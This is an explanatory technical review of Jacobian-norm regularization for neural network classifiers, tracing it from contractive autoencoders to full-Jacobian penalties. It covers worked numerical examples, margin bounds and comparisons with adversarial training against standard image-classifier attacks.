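# Penalizing the Jacobian of a classifier: Frobenius-norm regularization and its random-projection estimators

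## The Jacobian of a classifier and the penalty on it

Jacobian regularization trains a classifier so that small changes to its input make little difference to its output. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and picks one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training examples but does not prevent the answer from changing for inputs very close to them. Jacobian regularization adds to the training loss a term that grows with how quickly the class scores change as each input value changes.

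Some of the changes that matter come from an attacker, and others arise by chance, from sensor noise, blur or a different scanner. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a maxout network by shifting the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range between black and white, up or down according to the network's gradient. People could still read the digits, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that current models that combine images and text are still vulnerable to altered images. The penalty is also still in use, and *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) treats it as a standard baseline for judging a newer penalty.

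### Logits, the Jacobian and its norms

A classifier with $C$ classes and $d$ input values computes a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into $C$ scores $z = f(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}.$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. Training needs a measure of how wrong the answer is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy, which for a correct class $y$ equals

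$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}.$$

It is close to zero when the correct logit stands far above the others, and it grows as that lead shrinks and reverses.

The input-output Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $C$-by-$d$ matrix whose entry in row $c$ and column $i$ is $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score of class $c$ changes with input value $i$. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10 classes and 28-by-28 pixels, $J$ has 7,840 entries per image. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and 1,000 classes, it has about 268 million, so practical versions of the penalty estimate the Frobenius norm of $J$ without computing the whole matrix.

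The penalty uses the derivatives of the logits, not the probabilities, because softmax saturates. Once one class has nearly all the probability, the probabilities barely change however steep the logits are, so penalizing the derivatives of the probabilities would have little effect.

For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the input, the Jacobian gives the first-order expansion

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\varepsilon .$$

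Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the expansion is exact until $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cross into the next piece. The pieces can be tiny. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linearity even within a small perturbation, and more of it in the direction a gradient attack takes than in a random one. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to an altered copy that fools the network, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible because a curve with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. $J$ at $x$ is therefore a useful but fallible guide to how the network behaves nearby.

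Two numbers summarize the size of $J$. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries,

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c,i} J_{ci}^2},$$

and the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, but the two can lie far apart. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an $M$-by-$M$ matrix whose rows have length one. If the rows are all perpendicular, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{M}$ and the spectral norm is 1; if they all point the same way, both are $\sqrt{M}$.

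The Frobenius norm measures the average effect of random noise on the logits, while the spectral norm measures the largest effect that a change of given length can have, which roughly corresponds to an attack. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise added to the input, with independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, then the expected squared length of $J\varepsilon$ is exactly $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. Reducing the Frobenius norm limits the spectral norm, but it also reduces the logits' sensitivity to changes in directions that no attacker would choose.

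### An example in numbers

Take a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, $f(x) = Wx$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = (1,\ 0.5)$ the logits are $(2.5,\ 1,\ -1)$ and the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the predicted class is 1. Because $f$ is linear, $J$ equals $W$ at every input. Its squared entries sum to $4+1+0+4+1+0 = 10$, so the Frobenius norm is about 3.16. The spectral norm is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65.

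Now change the input by $\varepsilon = (-0.3,\ 0.4)$, a vector of length 0.5. The change in the logits is

$$J\varepsilon = (-0.6+0.4,\ \ 0.8,\ \ 0.3) = (-0.2,\ 0.8,\ 0.3),$$

and the new logits are $(2.3,\ 1.8,\ -0.7)$. The lead of class 1 over class 2 has dropped from 1.5 to 0.5, and the answer stands.

The logits moved by a distance of 0.88, less than the maximum of $2.65 \times 0.5 = 1.32$. An input change of the same length, 0.5, in the direction $(1,1)$ reaches that maximum but widens the lead of class 1 to about 1.85, so the direction in which $J$ stretches most is harmless here. Whether the predicted class changes depends on the difference between two rows of $J$, which is $(2,-1)$ for classes 1 and 2. The shortest input change that makes their logits equal is $(-0.6,\ 0.3)$, which points in the opposite direction to this difference and has length 0.67.

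### The penalized loss

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the squared Frobenius norm to the loss, averaged over the batch $B$ of training examples that the network processes in one step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \mathrm{CE}(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ scales the second term, and they set it to 0.01 on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use a variant that takes the square root of the summed squares, so the values of $\lambda$ in the two papers are not directly comparable.

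Cross-entropy training widens the gap between the correct logit and the rest, and an easy way to do this is to make every logit change faster with the input. The penalty pushes every derivative towards zero. Minimizing the penalty alone would produce a perfectly stable but useless classifier, with the same logits for every input.

The cross-entropy and the penalty have to be minimized together, as the example shows. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its cross-entropy is 0.23 and its penalty is 0.05. Halving every weight reduces the squared norm from 10 to 2.5, but it also halves the logits. The nearest tie between classes 1 and 2 stays at distance 0.67, and the cross-entropy rises to 0.50. Shrinking $J$ by rescaling the whole function therefore gains nothing. The penalty helps only if training finds a function that has smaller slopes around the training points and still maintains the gap between the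 logits.

### Why this is not weight decay

For a linear classifier the penalty is an old acquaintance. Since $J = W$ at every input, the second term of the loss becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights times a constant. That is weight decay, also known as $L^2$ regularization, one of the standard ways to keep a model from overfitting. (A bias added to the logits has no effect on $J$, so the penalty leaves it alone.)

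In a deep network the chain rule makes $J$ a product. With weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$,

$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 ,$$

where each $D_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the derivatives of the units in layer $l$. For ReLU units these are 1 where the unit is active and 0 where it is not. Weight decay adds up the squares of each matrix separately and takes no account of the input. The Jacobian penalty depends on how the matrices multiply together, and on which units a given $x$ switches on.

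Weight decay and the Jacobian penalty can rank two networks in opposite orders, even when each has only one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$. For positive $u$ and $x$, the derivative is $uv$. With $u = v = 2$, the squared weights sum to 8 and the squared derivative is 16. With $u = 4$ and $v = 0.25$, the squared weights sum to about 16 and the squared derivative is 1. At positive $x$, the second network therefore has about twice the weight-decay penalty but one sixteenth of the Jacobian penalty. For negative $x$, the derivative is zero in both networks.

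Small weights still limit $J$, but only loosely. Sokolić and colleagues show that the norm of $J$ is at most the product of the layers' norms. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues measured a Frobenius norm of 32.9 without regularization, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty. Weight decay thus achieved much of the reduction that the Jacobian penalty did, though the comparison covers only one setting of each.

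### Perturbations and attacks

Any claim about robustness needs a measure of how large a change is. An L2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which may concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many. An L∞ limit bounds the largest change to any single input value, so all of them may change by that much. In the example above, the smallest L∞ change that ties classes 1 and 2 moves the first input down by 0.5 and the second up by 0.5. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.71, slightly more than the 0.67 of the smallest L2 change.

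With many inputs, a perturbation can change each input only slightly and still have a large L2 length. Altering all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, for example, gives an L2 length of 2.8. Goodfellow and colleagues also used the number of inputs to explain why tiny changes can alter a classifier's output so much. If the weights of a linear score have average magnitude $m$, changing each of $d$ inputs by $r$, with signs matched to the weights, shifts the score by $r\,m\,d$. This shift grows with $d$ even when $r$ is fixed. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they shift the score far less.

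Most attacks on a classifier follow the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input. That gradient is $J^\top(p - e_y)$, where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector for the correct class. The penalty shrinks the $J$ in this product. Five attacks recur in the evidence.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every input value by the same amount $r$ in the direction that raises the loss. Its single step, $\varepsilon = r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE})$, is fast to compute but often far from the most damaging change.

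Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and moves the result back inside the size limit after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points near each image. It reached similar losses each time, so they proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the nearest misclassified point, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest class boundary as in the example above, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

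The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for a nearby misclassified point. It minimizes the size of the change to the input plus a constant times a term that stays positive until a chosen wrong class has the largest logit. A search over the constant then finds the smallest change that still makes the classifier choose that class.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a search for the nearest misclassified point, and an attack that uses no gradients. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a minimal test for any new defense. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, uses AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

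FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack yield a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under an attack of a stated size. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner yield a fooling distance, the size of the smallest successful change they find. Both numbers are upper bounds, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more inputs or with smaller changes. The true values can be much lower. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then fooled it on every image. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, all but two scored lower than the papers had reported.

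Very large logits can cause such failures, which matters for a penalty that changes the scale of the logits. On one published model, the logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value, and PGD failed. Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the model's predictions, and the attack began to work.

### The rival method and the two questions

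The usual point of comparison is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attack has just altered, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and FGSM-altered images and brought the error of their MNIST network on FGSM attacks down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\varepsilon \in S} \mathrm{CE}(x+\varepsilon,\, y)\Big],$$

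where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of allowed changes, and used PGD for the inner maximum. Adversarial training probes the loss some way out from $x$, in the worst direction that the attack can find. The Jacobian penalty controls the slope at $x$ itself, in every direction at once, and needs no attack during training.

The Jacobian penalty also keeps flattening the function around images whose classification no allowed change could alter, which may remove slope that the classifier needs to tell its classes apart. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar objection to a form of weight decay, because a penalty added to the loss keeps acting even after the model classifies an example with a large enough margin, whereas adversarial training can stop at that point.

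Two empirical questions remain. The first is how much the penalty improves robustness to non-adversarial noise and to attacks strong enough to be a reliable test. The second is how much it lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test inputs. The penalty has no effect at $\lambda = 0$, and at a very large $\lambda$ the classifier gives nearly the same logits for every input, so any case for the penalty depends on the results at intermediate values.

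## From contractive autoencoders to the full classifier Jacobian

Penalties on derivatives with respect to the input go back at least to 1991, when Drucker and LeCun penalized the gradient of the loss and called the method double backpropagation. *Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) penalized the squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian in autoencoders, which learn to describe their inputs without labels and were not yet classifiers.

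An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a list of hidden values $h$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$. Rifai and colleagues gave each part one layer of sigmoid units,

$$h = \sigma(Wx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sigma(W^\top h + c), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and minimized the sum, over all training inputs, of

$$L(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda\,\|J_{\mathrm{enc}}(x)\|_F^2 .$$

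Here $L$ measures the reconstruction error, and $J_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the Jacobian of the encoder, with entries $\partial h_i/\partial x_j$. They then added an output layer to the encoder and trained the whole network to classify in the ordinary way. The penalty therefore affected the classifier's initial weights but was never applied to the logits.

### The closed form for one sigmoid layer

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the chain rule gives

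$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = h_i(1-h_i)\,W_{ij}.$$

The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ does not depend on $j$. Squaring every entry and adding them up therefore gives one term per hidden unit:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{enc}}(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2 .$$

Evaluating the penalty requires no backward pass and takes about as much computation as evaluating the reconstruction error, because the network has already computed every $h_i$ for the reconstruction and the inner sums are the same for all inputs. The formula holds for one layer only. To build deeper encoders, Rifai and colleagues trained one contractive layer, then trained a second on its output.

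The formula also shows that the penalty gets smaller when the weights shrink or when the hidden units move towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. With the same weights, a unit at 0.95 contributes about 28 times less than a unit at 0.5. Training on MNIST relied heavily on this second effect, with 86% of the contractive autoencoder's hidden units below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% in a plain autoencoder and 13% in one with weight decay.

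### How reconstruction keeps some of the sensitivity

On its own, the penalty would make $h$ constant. The reconstruction error prevents this, but only in directions where the training data vary. If two training images differ by a slight rotation, for example, the encoder has to give them different hidden values so that the decoder can reconstruct both. In directions where the data never vary, the penalty can flatten the encoder without increasing the reconstruction error.

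A linear case makes the trade visible. Suppose that all data points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at $(t, 0)$ with the average of $t^2$ equal to 1, and that the encoder has one linear unit, $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The decoder reuses the weights and returns $(w_1h,\ w_2h)$. The average of the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty is

$$(1-w_1^2)^2 + w_1^2w_2^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

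which is smallest at $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1^2 = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the encoder keeps a slope of 0.97 along the data and has none across them. (From $\lambda = 2$ upwards, both weights are zero and the code is useless.) The shared weights matter here. With separate ones, the encoder could shrink a hundredfold and the decoder grow a hundredfold, which would satisfy the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

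Rifai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the singular values of $J_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions. On greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the other autoencoders tested, as one would expect if it stayed sensitive to a few directions of variation and flattened the rest. The penalty measures slopes only at the training points, so *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* adds a penalty on the second derivatives, meant to extend the flat region further from those points.

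In a classifier, cross-entropy replaces the reconstruction error. It counteracts the Jacobian penalty only along input directions that help separate the classes. This is a weaker constraint than reconstruction, because a classifier does not need to distinguish two images of the same digit.

### What contractive pre-training achieved

On MNIST, a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had an error rate of 1.14% after contractive pre-training, 1.68% after pre-training with weight decay and 1.78% after pre-training as a plain autoencoder. The closest result was 1.18%, from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean inputs from copies with added Gaussian noise. The difference is four images in a test set of 10,000. On the grey CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 47.9% for the contractive version, 49.0% for the best denoising version and 55.5% for the plain autoencoder.

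Encoders with a smaller Jacobian norm usually had a lower final error. One exception was a denoising autoencoder trained with randomly blanked pixels, which had a larger average norm than the autoencoder with weight decay but classified MNIST more accurately.

Rifai and colleagues then compared a stack of two contractive layers with three-layer stacks of other kinds on seven harder tasks. The contractive stack had the lowest error on four of them. On digits with random-noise backgrounds, its error was 10.9%, compared with 6.7% for the best method, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are an older kind of unsupervised network. A penalty on derivatives controls the response to small changes in the input, and a noisy background is a large change.

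### A contractive penalty for each layer of a classifier

Three years later, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the penalty to classifiers as a defense against attacks. They had first tried cleaning attacked digits with a separate autoencoder before classification, which corrected at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, even smaller changes to the input caused errors than with the classifier alone. For a convolutional network, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that the classifier itself had to be trained to be insensitive to such changes.

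The penalty they wanted was the norm of the full Jacobian, from input to output. They judged it too expensive to compute and replaced it with a sum over layers,

$$\sum_{j} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F ,$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $h_j$ the output of layer $j$, and the last $h_j$ the output of the network. Each term concerns a single layer, so the cheap calculation from the contractive autoencoder applies again. They called the result a deep contractive network.

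They tested with L-BFGS, an early attack named after the optimizer it uses. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of the size of the change to the input and the loss for a chosen wrong class. The table shows their results on MNIST.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, contractive | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
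| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack had to distort the images 8% to 27% more, but it still succeeded on practically all of them. Three of the four networks lost clean accuracy, and the error of the convolutional network rose by a third. Gu and Rigazio also achieved much of the gain with a simpler method, training with Gaussian noise in every layer instead. The 200-unit network trained this way reached a distortion of 0.099 at the same clean error of 2.0%.

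The attack was also a fairly weak test. The original version searches for the best balance between distortion size and loss on each image, but Gu and Rigazio saved time by fixing that balance once for each network, so the distortions in the table are probably well above the smallest that would have worked. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, objects that the evidence covers only L-BFGS attacks and that many stronger ones have appeared since. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) counts the method among the earliest defenses and also notes that the attack still found images that fooled it.

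Gu and Rigazio wrote that the layer-wise objective, which approximates the full one, "limits the capacity of the neural network" and does not guarantee a good solution to the full objective. They called for a study of how much the approximation reduces performance, but did not run that comparison.

### The full Jacobian, and a different shortcut

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues returned to the full Jacobian in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*. According to their theory, its spectral norm should be small near each training point. Differentiating a spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition for every input, so they penalized the squared Frobenius norm instead. They used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities.

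Each row of this matrix is the gradient of one output and needs its own backward pass. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the penalty made a training step ten times slower. For large networks, Sokolić and colleagues therefore used a shortcut that they also called per-layer, though it differs from Gu and Rigazio's. For each training image, they picked one class at random. At each layer, they penalized the squared length of the gradient of that class's output with respect to the layer's input, treating that input as fixed. Each term thus covers everything from that layer up to the output. At the first layer, the gradient is one random row of the full Jacobian. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this penalty made a training step 58% slower.

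They ran no attacks, but accuracy on unaltered images improved throughout. A small convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits reached 96.0% with the full penalty, against 94.0% with weight decay. The gap was smaller with 50,000 digits (99.35% against 99.10%). On depth images of hand gestures made by people absent from the training set, accuracy was 46.8% against 45.1%.

The per-layer version also raised the accuracy of a residual network (a deep network with connections that skip layers) on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, from 55.7% to 62.8%. On ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, test accuracy rose from 28.3% to 35.7% while training accuracy fell from 89.8% to 59.5%, a clear sign of less overfitting. Random cropping and recolouring of the training images gave most of the same benefit, and adding the penalty to them gained less than one point. Sokolić and colleagues used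 the full penalty on the smaller networks and the per-layer version on the residual ones, so these figures do not measure what is lost by replacing the full penalty with the per-layer version.

### Why penalizing each layer constrains a network more

The output's sensitivity to the input depends only on the product of the layers' Jacobians, whereas Gu and Rigazio's penalty applies to each layer's Jacobian separately. Making every factor small makes the product small, but the product can also be small when some factors are large, because one layer can cancel what another has amplified.

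Take the function

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1),$$

a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. It rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat everywhere else. Suppose there are two training points, $x=-1$ from one class and $x=2$ from the other. The derivative is zero at both, so a penalty on the full Jacobian leaves this function alone. At $x=2$, however, both hidden units are active. The derivatives in the first layer are $(1,1)$ and the weights in the second are $(1,-1)$, so each layer has a squared norm of 2. A layer-wise penalty shrinks these weights and with them the step that tells the two classes apart.

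The example also shows a weakness of the full penalty, which misses the steep stretch between 0 and 1 because no training point lies there. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) address this objection, reporting that in their experiments on real and synthetic data, gradient descent rarely ended in solutions that were flat at the training points but badly behaved elsewhere.

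In a deep network, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms can be far larger than the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian. For example, suppose a network has four layers of 784 ReLU units, and each weight matrix has perpendicular rows of length one and therefore a spectral norm of 1. The network cannot lengthen a vector, but the product of the four Frobenius norms is about 615,000. Any limit below that value would rule out this network, even though it is already stable.

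Sokolić and colleagues saw the same mismatch in trained networks. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 digits, fixing the length of every unit's weight vector so that the product of the layers' Frobenius norms grew with depth and width. The deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test digits, contrary to what the layer norms would suggest. The largest spectral norm of the full Jacobian fell with depth and width on the training digits but rose with depth on the test digits, so even the full Jacobian's norm at the training points is an imperfect guide to its norm at other inputs.

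### DREG, a layer-wise penalty from 2026

Layer-wise penalties remain attractive because they are simple. In June 2026 Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposed

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(l)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(l)}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $z_i^{(l)}$ is the input to unit $i$ of layer $l$, $W_i^{(l)}$ holds the weights of that unit and $\phi'$ is the derivative of its activation function. For a sigmoid, $\phi'(z_i)$ is $h_i(1-h_i)$, so this is the contractive autoencoder's closed form, averaged over the layers of a classifier. Martnishn's case for it turns the cancellation argument around: a network can have a harmless gradient from input to output while single layers inside it amplify and distort, and a penalty on the whole cannot detect that.

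The experiment had 960 runs, covering four activation functions, six regularization settings, eight datasets and five random seeds. All networks were small, with two or three hidden layers. DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, against 76.55% for dropout (switching off random units during training), 76.43% for spectral normalization (limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix), 76.37% for weight decay, 76.36% for a penalty on the gradient of the loss and 76.27% for no regularizer. DREG's advantage was statistically significant over weight decay, the gradient penalty and no regularizer, but not over dropout or spectral normalization.

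These margins are small, and they are weak evidence about how the methods handle altered inputs. The largest gain, 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, came on MNIST with 40% of the training labels made wrong, which tests resistance to bad labels. On heartbeat recordings with strong Gaussian noise, the gain was 0.07 points. Martnishn ran no attacks and warns against extending the results to them. The experiment also did not include a penalty on the full Jacobian, so the comparison Gu and Rigazio asked for in 2014 is missing here too.

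### Logits, probabilities or loss

A penalty on the full Jacobian still requires choosing which output to differentiate. Sokolić and colleagues differentiated the probabilities. Varga and colleagues, Jakubovitz and Giryes, and later Hoffman and colleagues differentiated the logits, the values before the softmax. Double backpropagation differentiates the loss. Varga and colleagues worked out the algebra that relates these three derivatives.

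The softmax has a Jacobian of its own,

$$S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top ,$$

with $p_c(1-p_c)$ on the diagonal and $-p_cp_k$ elsewhere. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is $SJ$. As the network grows confident, every entry of $S$ goes to zero, and the penalty on $SJ$ fades with it. The diagonal entries have the same form as the factor $h(1-h)$ in the contractive autoencoder, and they offer the same way out: the network can lower the penalty by saturating, which here means making its logits larger.

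For the loss, start from the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the probabilities is $-1/p_y$ for the correct class and zero for the rest, so it selects row $y$ of $SJ$. Row $y$ of $S$ is $p_y(e_y-p)^\top$. The factor $p_y$ cancels, which leaves the gradient that most attacks follow, here written as a row:

$$(p-e_y)^\top J .$$

This is a single projection of $J$, a weighted sum of its rows. It also shrinks toward zero on every example that the network classifies correctly with confidence, because $p$ approaches $e_y$ there.

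For example, the three-class linear classifier from the previous section gives the correct class a probability of 0.80 at $x=(1,\ 0.5)$. Tripling all its weights raises this to 0.99 without moving any class boundary.

| Squared norm of | Original weights | Tripled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian of the logits | 10 | 90 |
| Jacobian of the probabilities | 0.24 | 0.011 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.21 | 0.0055 |

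When a change makes the logits three times as steep, the penalty on the logits grows ninefold, but the other two penalties shrink by factors of more than 20. Minimizing either of those two therefore favors the change.

The other two options also have advantages. Adding the same slope to every logit changes no probability or decision, but the penalty on the logits still includes that slope. Multiplying by the matrix $S$ removes it. The gradient of the loss has a further advantage because its weights compare the correct class with its most likely rivals, and those differences between rows determine whether the predicted class changes. However, penalizing this gradient leaves the other $C-1$ directions in the space of logits unconstrained.

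Varga and colleagues found that the penalty on the probabilities did consistently worse on MNIST than the alternatives, and that penalties computed after the softmax needed a more careful choice of $\lambda$. Fading cannot fully explain this, because the penalty on the loss also fades as the classifier grows confident, yet it did best on MNIST. For harder images, they preferred to replace $p-e_y$ with a random vector, which gives a projection of $J$ that does not fade with confidence and favours no direction.

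## What theory says a small Jacobian norm guarantees

Penalizing the Jacobian of the logits reduces its norm, which should increase the fooling distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes turned this idea into a lower bound on the L2 fooling distance.

### The margin bound

Suppose the classifier assigns $x$ to its correct class $y$. For every other class $k$, let $g_k = z_y - z_k$ be the gap between the two logits, and let $J_y$ and $J_k$ be the matching rows of $J$. To first order, a change $\varepsilon$ to the input turns the gap into

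$$g_k + (J_y - J_k)\,\varepsilon .$$

The gap shrinks fastest when $\varepsilon$ points against $J_y - J_k$, and it then reaches zero at a length of $g_k / \|J_y - J_k\|_2$. The class with the smallest such length gives the first-order fooling distance,

$$\rho \approx \min_{k \neq y} \frac{g_k}{\|J_y - J_k\|_2},$$

which is also what DeepFool computes at each of its steps.

The Frobenius norm enters through an inequality that holds for any two vectors, $\|a-b\|^2 \le 2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2$. (The right side exceeds the left by $\|a+b\|^2$.) Two rows of $J$ cannot have a larger sum of squares than all the rows together, so $\|J_y - J_k\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,\|J\|_F$ and

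$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k\neq y} g_k}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}.$$

A smallest gap of 4 and a norm of 10 give a bound of 0.28. If training lowers the norm to 1 while the gap falls only to 2, the bound rises to 1.41. But if training just halves all the logits, the gap falls to 2 and the norm to 5, so the bound stays at 0.28.

The penalty shrinks both the Jacobian norm in the denominator and the gaps in the numerator, so a lower norm is evidence of robustness only if the gaps have shrunk proportionally less. Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that training with both cross-entropy and the penalty must increase the distance, because cross-entropy increases the numerator and the penalty decreases the denominator. Their conclusion would follow if the penalty did not also shrink the gaps.

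The bound can also be far too small. In the three-class linear example, the gap of 1.5 and the norm of $\sqrt{10}$ give a bound of 0.34, half the true distance of 0.67. The bound is exact only when $J_y$ and $J_k$ are opposite vectors and every other row is zero. If all $C$ rows are perpendicular and equally long, the bound is too small by a factor of $\sqrt C$, which is about 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand.

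Part of this slack comes from the slope that all the logits share, which cancels in $J_y - J_k$. A rival method, cross-Lipschitz regularization, avoids the problem by penalizing the differences between rows. Jakubovitz and Giryes left it out of their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because its $C(C-1)/2$ terms took too long to compute. But the sum has a short form,

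$$\sum_{j<k}\|J_j - J_k\|_2^2 = C\,\|J\|_F^2 - \Big\|\sum_c J_c\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

which needs only the $C$ rows. Subtracting the average row from every row leaves all the differences unchanged, and in the example it raises the bound from 0.34 to 0.41.

### Why one point is not enough

A certificate must rule out every input change up to a stated size that would alter the predicted class. The margin bound cannot do this, because it uses the slope at $x$ and the classifier may be steeper a short distance away. Let $f$ be the ramp from the previous section, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat elsewhere, and let the two logits be $f(x)$ and $1-f(x)$. At $x=2$ the gap between the logits is 1 and $J$ is zero, so the bound is infinite, but the predicted class changes at $x=0.5$, which is 1.5 away.

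A valid guarantee needs a bound on the slope throughout a region. If $\|J_y - J_k\|_2$ stays below $M$ for every $k$ and at every point within distance $R$ of $x$, then no change shorter than both $R$ and $\min_k g_k/M$ can alter the predicted class. The penalty lowers the norm only at the training points. Jakubovitz and Giryes's informal argument has the same problem. It applies the mean value theorem to the line from an input to its altered copy, so the norm in the resulting inequality is evaluated at an unknown point on that line.

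They also measured the average norm at MNIST images and at copies altered by DeepFool. Without a defense it rose from 0.140 to 0.188, and with the penalty from 0.032 to 0.055. The penalized network was still much flatter at the altered images, although its norm had grown by 75%, compared with 34% for the undefended one. With adversarial training, the norm was about the same as without a defense at the original images (0.141) and barely higher at the altered ones (0.143). Only the ratios are safe to use here, because the measurements are probably not on the scale of the logits' Jacobian norm as defined. If 0.14 were that norm, a gap of just 2 would give a first-order bound of 10, more than the length of a typical MNIST image.

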